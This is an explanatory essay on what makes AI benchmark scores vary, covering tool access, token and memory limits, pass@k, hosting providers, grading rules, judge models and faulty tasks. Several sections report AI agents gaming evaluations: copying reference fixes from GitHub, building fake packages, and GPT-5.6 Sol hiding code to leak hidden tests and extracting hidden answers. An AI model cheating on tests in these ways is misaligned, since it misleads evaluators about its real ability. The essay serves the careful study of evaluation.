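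Checking is a normal part of programming, so a coding benchmark that lets the system run tests still measures programming ability. Dan and colleagues compared harnesses and found that, among runs of similar length in the same harness and programming language, the odds of solving a task were roughly twice as high when the system ran tests after its last edit. Testing may not explain all of this difference, because a run that is going well is more likely to reach the testing stage. The score would lose its meaning if the system could see the results of the hidden tests, since it could keep changing its patch until it passed.

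*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects, written so that a quick internet search should not answer them. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on it, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, page fetching and code execution, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises the results. The 7.9-point gain therefore combines the effects of calculation, checking and looking things up. It may also include the effect of the token budget, because the runs with tools could use up to 3 million tokens, with the history regularly compacted.

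DeepSeek reported a larger gain for V4-Pro-0813, from 42.7% to 60.0%. But as LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* notes, DeepSeek did not describe the tools, so readers can't tell whether its model used its tools better than Anthropic's model did or had better tools.

Looking up a physical constant to answer an HLE question is legitimate research, but finding a page that lists the question with its answer is not. Anthropic therefore blocks sites known to discuss the benchmark. A second Claude model reads every transcript and flags runs that appear to have found an answer on such a site, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases wrong.

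### Coding tests with the network closed

Looking up answers at run time is a particular problem for benchmarks like SWE-bench, because the fix for every public task is already on the internet. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The 114 it no longer solved are about a third of the tasks with copied solutions and 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

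A model that copies a solution may also be able to solve the task without it. An experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding software, supports this. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes using an auditing model to review the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 tasks, with no information about which had passed. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. Jain then removed the history of each code repository and blocked internet access except for downloads of software packages. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

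If 63% of the successes came from retrieval, those successes covered about 55% of all tasks. The score fell by 14 points, so the model still solved roughly three quarters of those tasks under the restrictions, assuming that the restrictions did not affect the other tasks. In both experiments, between a quarter and a third of the retrieved solutions depended on the retrieval. The model may have remembered the fix for some of the rest.

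Jain ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark with more programming languages. These are some of the results:

| System | Standard conditions | Strict conditions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
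| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under standard conditions and by 6.0 under strict ones, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two models disappears when they can't access the answers. The newer model is still better, and finding an accessible answer takes some skill, but not the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Jain blocked the repository history and the network together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The web was probably the main route to the answers on SWE-Bench Pro, because the auditor found web retrieval in 57% of the runs and searches of the history in 9%. Cursor's copies of the test environments also predated a repair by the SWE-bench team that removed later history. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt, since retrieval attempts became more common when Cursor told the model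 to work without stopping. Cursor has some commercial interest in the result, because it promotes its own benchmark built from private code. But its model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark that Dan and colleagues describe, produced the largest change. Its developers blocked code-hosting sites and hid test files that could reveal the answer. One model then failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed. Chance can't explain such an imbalance. The net loss is 171 tasks, or 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

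Dan and colleagues later checked Claude Opus 5 on their repaired set with the network open. The system contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%), and in 25 of those runs it downloaded the repository that the task came from. The earlier check found 351 copied solutions, but this difference doesn't show that newer models copy less, because the tasks and environments changed between the two checks and the model may have changed too.

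The 5% also doesn't measure how much an open network would raise the score. With the network closed, Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks, so internet access could have added at most 0.6 points. Evaluators can read transcripts to see how often a system looks for the answer, but they have to run the same tasks with the network closed to measure how much finding it raises the score.

Blocking internet access can also make a test unfair, because real programming often involves downloading packages and reading documentation. Jain allowed package downloads for this reason. Dan and colleagues allowed a connection only to the model and added missing facts, such as an exact package version, to a few task descriptions. When some agents could not download a package they needed, they made a fake one. Their work passed in the environment that contained the fake package but failed when Dan and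 colleagues applied the submitted patch to a fresh copy.

### Benchmarks that need the web

An evaluator can't turn off internet access when testing how well a system searches the web. BrowseComp, for example, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web. The system is meant to piece each answer together from ordinary pages, but if it finds a page that reveals the benchmark's answer, it gets the same mark for much less work. Researchers sometimes call this search-time contamination.

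In 2026, Anthropic investigated such cases in its own BrowseComp results. It improved its process for detecting unintended solutions and then revised two models' scores. In the best single-agent run of Claude Opus 4.6, it found three more unintended solutions and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found nine more, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

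Anthropic used a different correction for runs in which several copies of the model worked together. It blocked the pages that had leaked answers and ran the flagged questions again. Opus 4.6 still answered 8 of its 11 flagged questions correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Sonnet 4.6 answered 5 of 11 correctly, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Marking flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions can make a score too low. When the questions were rerun with the known leaks removed, the two models correctly answered 13 that would have been marked wrong. A rerun may make the score slightly too high, because the system gets a second attempt and its new search could find another leak that nobody has noticed.

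All four corrections are below one point, far smaller than the falls on SWE-Bench Pro. The single-agent corrections cover only the cases Anthropic's earlier process missed, so they understate the total effect of retrieval. Still, a coding agent usually knows which project to look up, while a system taking BrowseComp has to come across a leaked answer somewhere on the web. Retrieval also occurs on cybersecurity tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks, the US standards agency NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution it had found online and one in which o3 did.

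Evaluators have to keep extending their lists of blocked sites because, as Epoch AI points out, anyone can repost part of a benchmark anywhere on the web. This is one reason to save transcripts and check them again later, as Anthropic did.

### Several attempts at the same task

The pass@2 rule extends to any number of attempts: pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If evaluators make *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the usual estimate is:

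pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose only failed ones. The fraction is the share of selections that contain no success. With ten attempts and three successes, for example, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of these contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

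If the system solves the task 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The estimate from ten attempts was higher because the method is correct on average, but individual samples can give values that are too high or too low. If only one of the ten attempts had succeeded, the estimate would have been 50%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)*ᵏ*, which uses the observed success rate directly, gives too low a value on average.

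A system's pass@5, the share of tasks it solves at least once in five attempts, depends on how its successes are spread across tasks as well as on its average score. If a system has a 30% chance of solving each task, its score rises from 30% to 83% with five attempts. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, its score stays at 30%. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, Anthropic found that a given model's success rate was either at least 80% or at most 20% on two thirds of the tasks.

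Pass@*k* also relies on someone being able to recognise the successful attempt. On a benchmark, the grader does this with the answer key or hidden tests. A programmer with five candidate patches has no hidden tests and must choose one, perhaps by running the project's existing tests or having another model compare the patches. In the 30% example, a random choice would be right 30% of the time. A method that picks a correct patch in 60% of the cases where one exists would be right about half the time (0.83 × 0.6). That is better than 30% but well short of 83%, and the user pays five times as much.

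The higher figure is the relevant one when answers are easy to check reliably, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. It also suits some questions about risk, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. For most coding products, a score overstates what the user will get if the grader could choose among several attempts.

Rules for repeating failed runs can also give models extra attempts. In their comparison of harnesses, Dan and colleagues repeated any run that hit the time limit or crashed for infrastructure reasons, unless it had passed. They applied this rule to every model and harness, so the comparisons remain fair, but it can only raise the scores, because some tasks that ran out of time got a second chance.

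Scores in budget experiments vary from run to run, just as they do in comparisons of harnesses. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*). The pass@1 score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. If an evaluator doubles a token limit, runs the benchmark once more and sees a rise of two points, there is therefore little evidence that the limit mattered.

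### Token and time limits

Extra working time can raise a score more than switching to a newer model does. In ProgramBench, a model gets a compiled program with its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new code passes. Anthropic ran each model for five episodes of up to one million tokens, and each later episode started from the code the previous one left.

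| Model | After one episode | After five episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84% | 93% |

At equal budgets, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 3 points, while running five episodes instead of one adds 10 points to either model. Comparing Opus 5 after five episodes with Opus 4.8 after one would therefore show a 13-point rise, and the reverse would put the older model 7 points ahead. Running five episodes differs from pass@5 because each episode builds on earlier work and no grader picks the best result. Anthropic later reported a third score for Opus 5 on the same 166 tasks, 85.4%, using mini-SWE-agent with no time limit.

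A system can also divide its tokens among agents working in parallel. On BrowseComp, a team of ten copies of Opus 5 scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. Each copy had a limit of one million tokens, so the team had the same 10-million-token limit as the largest single-agent run. Anthropic found that cost rose with the number of agents, so the gain may come partly from using more of the allowed tokens and partly from dividing up the search.

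Higher reasoning effort usually raises scores up to a point. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks, Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44% at the next setting, xhigh, and 43% at the maximum setting. Low effort used 64% fewer output tokens than xhigh.

On the main set of FrontierCode, a benchmark of code changes, Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort, with 53.4%. At higher settings it tended to make more changes than the task required, such as tidying nearby code, and the grader penalises those even when they are useful. A short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss. The score therefore fell because of both the larger budget and the strict grading rule, and a user who welcomed the extra changes would not consider the results worse.

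How a time limit affects scores depends on how the evaluator grades unfinished runs. Dan and colleagues gave each task 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of its 642 runs, and 65 of those patches still passed. If they had counted every unfinished run as a failure, the model would have scored about 85% instead of 94.9%. A longer limit could have raised the score by at most 2 points, by letting the model pass the other 13 runs that reached the limit.

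Runs on these tasks usually failed for reasons other than running out of tokens. In the comparison of harnesses, which set no token limit, the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Harder tasks take longer, so this doesn't mean that long runs cause failure, but it does suggest that many failed runs needed a better approach more than a larger token allowance.

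### Memory and processors

A coding agent works in a container, an isolated software environment with a share of a computer's memory and processing power. The evaluator can set a guaranteed amount of each and a hard limit. If the agent exceeds the memory limit, even briefly, the computer stops the container and the attempt fails.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose developers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Its setup enforced the recommended amounts as a hard limit, while the leaderboard's setup let tasks exceed them temporarily. Anthropic then ran one Claude model in the same harness at six resource levels,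 from the hard limit to no limit, and the score rose by 6 points across that range.

Between the strict limit and three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the amount and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. Without a limit, the agent could use methods that would not otherwise have worked, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

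The first increase in resources mainly makes the test more reliable, because a brief peak in memory use no longer ends an attempt that might have succeeded. Further increases change what the test measures. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages, which works on a machine with ample memory but exhausts the memory on a small one. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and succeed on both. A tight limit therefore favors programs that use little memory, which is reasonable if the evaluator intends to test for that.

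The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times the baseline memory, the score rose by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would produce. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until evaluators report and match these settings.

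To address the problem, Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives some tasks longer time limits and more memory and processing power. On this version, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5, against 51.8% on the public leaderboard, and 42.0% for Fable 5, against 44.5%. Anthropic considers both differences to be within the noise, as we would expect if the machine now affects scores less. A direct test would be to repeat the resource experiment on the new tasks.

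### The same model from different providers

Many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them through an API. In principle, an evaluator gets the same model from each company. To test this, Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model, though the size of the differences varied.

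Many of the errors came from the providers, not from gaps in the model's knowledge. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived, and others returned empty or incomplete replies. Several cut replies off below the length they advertised. GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some answers on this benchmark, so Epoch AI left out a few providers that did not allow that many. Providers also served GLM-4.6, a newer model at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators are therefore most likely to get a score that is too low just after a release, when interest is greatest.

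Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted the question as wrong if every retry failed. This makes sense for measuring a provider's quality, but it exaggerates the provider's effect on published benchmark scores, because evaluators would normally repeat the request until it worked, as Epoch AI does for its own published results. GPQA-Diamond is also small, so differences between scores may be due to chance. When Epoch AI changed only the prompt and a setting that controls randomness, GPT-OSS scored anywhere from 74% to 80%, and those differences were not statistically significant.

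A model's score can depend on which API an evaluator's software uses to send prompts and receive replies, even when the developer hosts the model itself. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench between its own API and a widely used standard one. One possible cause is that the standard API drops the model's earlier reasoning, as ARC Prize's Standard harness did, but Epoch AI does not identify the cause.

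An evaluator can look for a faulty provider by first trying to reproduce a score that the developer has published. The developer's own API is a useful reference, because a large gap between its score and another provider's on the same questions suggests a problem with the other provider. However, Epoch AI notes that developers' APIs often offer weaker data security than other providers, so the evaluator may not want to send them questions from a private benchmark.

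## The same answers graded under different rules

A change of grading rule is easier to isolate than a change of harness, tools or budget. Those changes produce new answers, and some of them will differ by chance. To compare two grading rules, the evaluator grades the saved outputs of one set of runs under both rules and subtracts one score from the other. In the formula for a score, every output *yᵢ* stays the same and only the grader *g* or the combining rule *r* changes, so the difference can't come from the model.

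Re-grading measures only how a different rule changes the score for a fixed set of answers. The system might have answered differently, and earned a different score, if it had been told about that rule beforehand. For example, a coding agent told that a person will review its patch may write a tidier one than an agent told that only tests will be run.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

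In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

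METR then estimated the 50% time horizon from the same runs in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An earlier METR evaluation put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The estimate for Sol is below or far above that figure, depending on the grading rule.

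Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol would have failed all of those tasks without the exploit, and counting them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. The truth is probably in between. In Cursor's experiment on SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 still solved roughly three quarters of the tasks for which it had previously retrieved the fix, although METR's longest tasks may be much harder to solve honestly. Discarding the attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several long tasks that could have shown the limits of Sol's ability.

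The estimates are so far apart because METR gets the time horizon from a fitted curve. For a task that takes a skilled person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a hypothetical model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks, a curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 10 hours. Raising the success rate on the 16-hour tasks to 60% moves the crossing to 30 hours, and raising it to 75% moves the crossing to 256 hours. With five 16-hour tasks and six attempts at each, the difference between 60% and 75% is only four or five attempts.

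METR's real curve uses many more tasks, but few of them are long. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) reports in *Time Horizon 1.1* that it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30. Estimates of 71 or 270 hours therefore extend the curve well beyond any task that Sol attempted. METR warns on its results tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

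METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest is within the range of the tasks, but it depends on which runs the reviewers identified as cheating. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a stricter instruction might have produced different answers to grade. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI shared that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

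The same question seems to have come up with GPT-5.4. An AI-generated news article by Smith, based on results shared by an observer, reports that the model has a horizon of about 5.7 hours if attempts to manipulate the evaluation code count as failures. The article attributes the model's higher score to those attempts.

### Changing the curve and keeping the marks

A time horizon can also change when every mark stays the same. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. The fitting procedure was meant to find the curve that best matched a model's successes and failures, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for strong models, and removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to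 20%. The penalty also tended to shorten weak models' horizons, so the mistake had exaggerated the growth from old models to new ones.

Better scores can shorten a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the curve flatter, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allowed the curve to fall more steeply, in line with the results on longer tasks. The same change almost doubled the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, to over two hours.

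METR tried several other reasonable ways of calculating Opus 4.6's horizon, which was 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. Different curve shapes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A rough correction for errors in the human task times gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, gave 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR found that almost all of the drop without the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks that reward optimisation. Opus 4.6 is generally good at such work, and it succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Contamination could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. A handful of tasks seem to account for nearly five hours of the estimate.

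Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that all these alternatives fall within METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. But an interval around one model's result does not make figures from different versions of the analysis comparable. Comparing an Opus 4.5 horizon published in January 2026 with a newer model's horizon published in April requires the corrected figure for Opus 4.5.

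### Partial credit and full success

Some benchmarks give credit for each completed part of a task, while others give credit only for the whole. Suppose a task has ten necessary steps, and a model passes each step 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its partial credit averages 90%, but it completes the whole task only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a new model passes each step 95% of the time, average partial credit rises 5 points to 95% and full success rises 25 points to 60%, so a developer could truthfully report either gain.

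The gap between the two scores depends on how failed steps are spread across attempts. If a system completes all ten steps in 90% of its attempts and none in the rest, it scores 90% under both rules. Publishing both scores gives readers some idea of whether a system tends to fail completely or to miss one step near the end. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for visual games, reports a success rate and a progress score for this kind of comparison.

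Researchers had reported that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the same arithmetic to show how steady improvement in the steps can look like a sudden jump in the final score. In the ten-step example, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% raises full success only from 0.1% to 2.8%, which looks like no progress on most charts. Raising it from 80% to 95% raises full success from 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by how close they came to the right answer, the improvement was smoother and the sharp jumps disappeared.

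One reply is that full success may be what people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a sudden rise in the share of correct sums can matter even if accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) raises a different objection. It compares scores with training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and finds that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even on a continuous measure of success. All-or-nothing grading can therefore explain some apparent jumps, but probably not all.

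### Points for efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit in an unusual way, because a system can complete a level and still receive almost nothing for it. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level score is:

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, a system that takes 100 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Without the square, it would score 10%. An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, and *Schema* (2026), a paper that evaluates agents on the public games, notes that later levels count for more. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a very efficient level can make up for a slow one but not for an unfinished one.

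Very different performances can get the same score. A system scores 25% if it completes every level with twice the baseline number of actions, or if it matches the baseline on levels worth a quarter of the total weight and then gets stuck. Squaring the ratio also helps explain why OpenAI's estimate of the average human score is only 48%. Someone who finishes every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would get that score, because (1/1.44)² is about 0.48.

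An evaluator who has saved the action counts can apply a new baseline without rerunning the games. Raising the baseline from 10 actions to 12 multiplies a level score by 1.44, unless the score reaches its cap. Evaluators who raise the human baseline therefore have to re-score every earlier model, or newer models will appear to have improved more than they did.

### Stronger tests for old patches

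SWE-bench is well suited to re-grading because many developers publish the patches their systems submitted. Researchers can run new tests on those patches and look for false passes.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests. Their program ran each test on the project's reference solution and on an AI system's patch that had already passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case. One task in the plotting library seaborn required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both inputs, *x* and *y*. A patch from IBM's system passed that test but stopped with an error on the new one, which had missing values only in *x*.

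Yu and colleagues also found a bug in the software that reads the test results. When a test's name and result appeared on different lines of the log, the software could record the wrong name and miss the actual test. Fixing this changed the list of required tests for more than half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With the fix and the new tests combined, they found 169 false passes among the published patches for Verified and 176 among those for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark.

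Most scores changed little. Amazon Q Developer Agent, which had led the Verified leaderboard, lost seven false passes and fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. The second-placed system, devlo, lost three and fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left the two tied.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a larger effect without writing any new tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project's programmers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues ran all the project's test files and counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference solution passed. They ran those tests 20 times on the reference solution to exclude unreliable ones, and ignored tests of coding style.

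They then used a second tool, PatchDiff, to look for differences in behaviour between each patch and the reference solution. The last column shows what the scores would be if every patch with such a difference counted as a failure.

| System | Original score | With all developer tests | Without patches that PatchDiff flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
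| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The last column is too strict to serve as a corrected score, because an issue often allows more than one reasonable behaviour. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the flagged patches, judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a mode in which SymPy reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch turned off the check in that mode, so SymPy would also accept coordinates that were imaginary.

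Combining both methods, Wang and colleagues estimate that false passes raised the three scores by an average of just over 6 points (6.2 in the paper's abstract and 6.4 in its introduction). The estimate counts only the patches they were sure about, so the true figure could be higher.

Both studies examined OpenHands, which originally scored 53.0%. *UTBoost* lowered the score to 51.8% with additional tests and log repair, while running all the developer tests lowered it to 49.2%. A small drop under stronger tests may therefore mean only that the new tests missed most of the errors. Both studies examined only patches that had passed, so their corrections could only lower scores. Finding false fails requires examining the rejected patches too.

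### Maintainers in place of tests

A project may reject a patch even if it passes good tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 patches written by five AI models. The patches covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks in three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

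To see how strict the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points below their scores from the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

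Some of the rejected patches had passed the tests even though they did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or did not follow the project's standards. Rejecting these working patches changes what is measured, from whether a patch fixes the issue to whether the project would accept it as it stands. A company that wants to use an agent's patches without much editing should care about acceptance, but the test-based score was not wrong to count working patches as solved, because fixing the issue was the task SWE-bench set.

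The agents might have done better if they had known about the review. They also had only one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR says better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems. However, METR told the maintainers not to require new tests with each patch, which favoured the agents.

METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the automated tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such patches from 27 tasks, and they accepted a patch from only one task. OpenAI's audit found far more false fails, but it focused on tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. METR's sample is too small to rule out a moderate number of false fails across the whole benchmark.

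The maintainers' adjusted scores also rose more slowly than the test scores, with a gap of 9.6 points a year between the two rates. If this difference is real, the benchmark overstated how fast the models improved as well as how well they performed. But the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

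The same reviews also show how much a score can depend on the rubric. Besides accepting or rejecting each patch, the maintainers estimated how far it had progressed towards one they would accept. The human patches averaged about 90% on this scale, although the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. When METR counted any AI patch with more than 80% progress as a pass, the unadjusted gap to the automated tests shrank from 35 points to 24. The more lenient rule raised the models' average score by about 11 points on the same patches and reviews.

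### Replacing a judging model

Many benchmarks with open-ended answers use a language model as the grader, and evaluators sometimes replace it with a newer one. The effect depends on how often each judge makes a mistake in either direction. If a system answers a share *s* of the questions correctly, and the judge wrongly passes a share *e* of the incorrect answers and wrongly fails a share *f* of the correct ones, the reported score is:

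*s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*e*

Suppose an old judge fails 5% of correct answers and passes 5% of incorrect ones (again, the numbers are invented). A system that answers 60% of the questions correctly will score 59%, and one that answers 30% correctly will score 32%. A new judge also fails 5% of correct answers but passes 20% of incorrect ones, perhaps because it more often accepts wrong answers that are explained confidently. The two systems now score 65% and 42.5%. The weaker system gains more because it gives more incorrect answers that the new judge might pass.

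The more lenient judge raises both systems' scores and narrows the gap between them from 27 points to 22.5. If an evaluator switches to this judge when the stronger system comes out and doesn't re-grade the weaker one, the published rise will be 33 points, from 32% to 65%, while the real difference is 30 points.

These error rates may also differ between systems. A judge might mark long answers too generously, for example, which would favour a system that writes them. An evaluator can check for this by having both judges mark the same saved answers from several systems, then asking people to mark the answers on which the judges disagree and a sample of those on which they agree, because both judges can make the same mistake. The maintainers' reviews suggest that more than one person should mark each answer, since even experts rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had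 once accepted.

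## Audits of faulty tasks and the scores after repair

A better grader can't fix a task whose description omits something the tests require. An evaluator who suspects such a fault has to compare the task's description, tests and reference solution, then repair or remove the task. In 2026, auditors found faults in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and 42% of those in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Models scored higher on the repaired versions.

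### Kinds of defect

A common fault is a requirement that appears in the tests but not in the description. One SWE-bench Verified task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to add type hints to the diagrams that pylint draws of a program. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the first test runs. OpenAI found a related fault in a SymPy task. The project's programmers had fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

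Sometimes the task description contradicts the tests. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the description says that a function receives an Element, but the test gives it a Document, which is a different kind of web-page object. The test environment can also be broken. One test in the teleport project needs a program called SoftHSM, which the test machine lacked. The machine skipped the test, and the grader counted that as a failure whatever code the system had written.

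Unlike all these faults, which make correct solutions fail, weak tests let incorrect solutions pass. Dan and colleagues describe a task in the flipt project that requires a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests check only error handling, so a cache that never stores or finds anything passes.

A description can also leak the solution. One Pro description specified which block of code to change inside which function. A system that follows this advice may pass with a correct patch, but the task no longer tests whether it can find the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a task may still be valid if the system's future users will write equally explicit reports.

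In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) found 37 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the solution in the issue or its discussion. They also discounted successes by an early agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, that looked suspicious because of leaks or incorrect fixes. This cut the agent's score on Verified from 22.4% to 10.0%, and a similar screening cut its score on the original SWE-bench from 12.47% to 3.97%. These drops combine false passes with successes on tasks that were too easy. The lower scores also count every leaked task as a failure, although the agent might have solved some of them without the leak.

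### How defects change the score

Let *q* be the true solve rate, the share of tasks that the system really solves. Let *f* be the share of solved tasks that get a false fail, and *g* the share of unsolved tasks that get a false pass. Then:

observed score = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*g*

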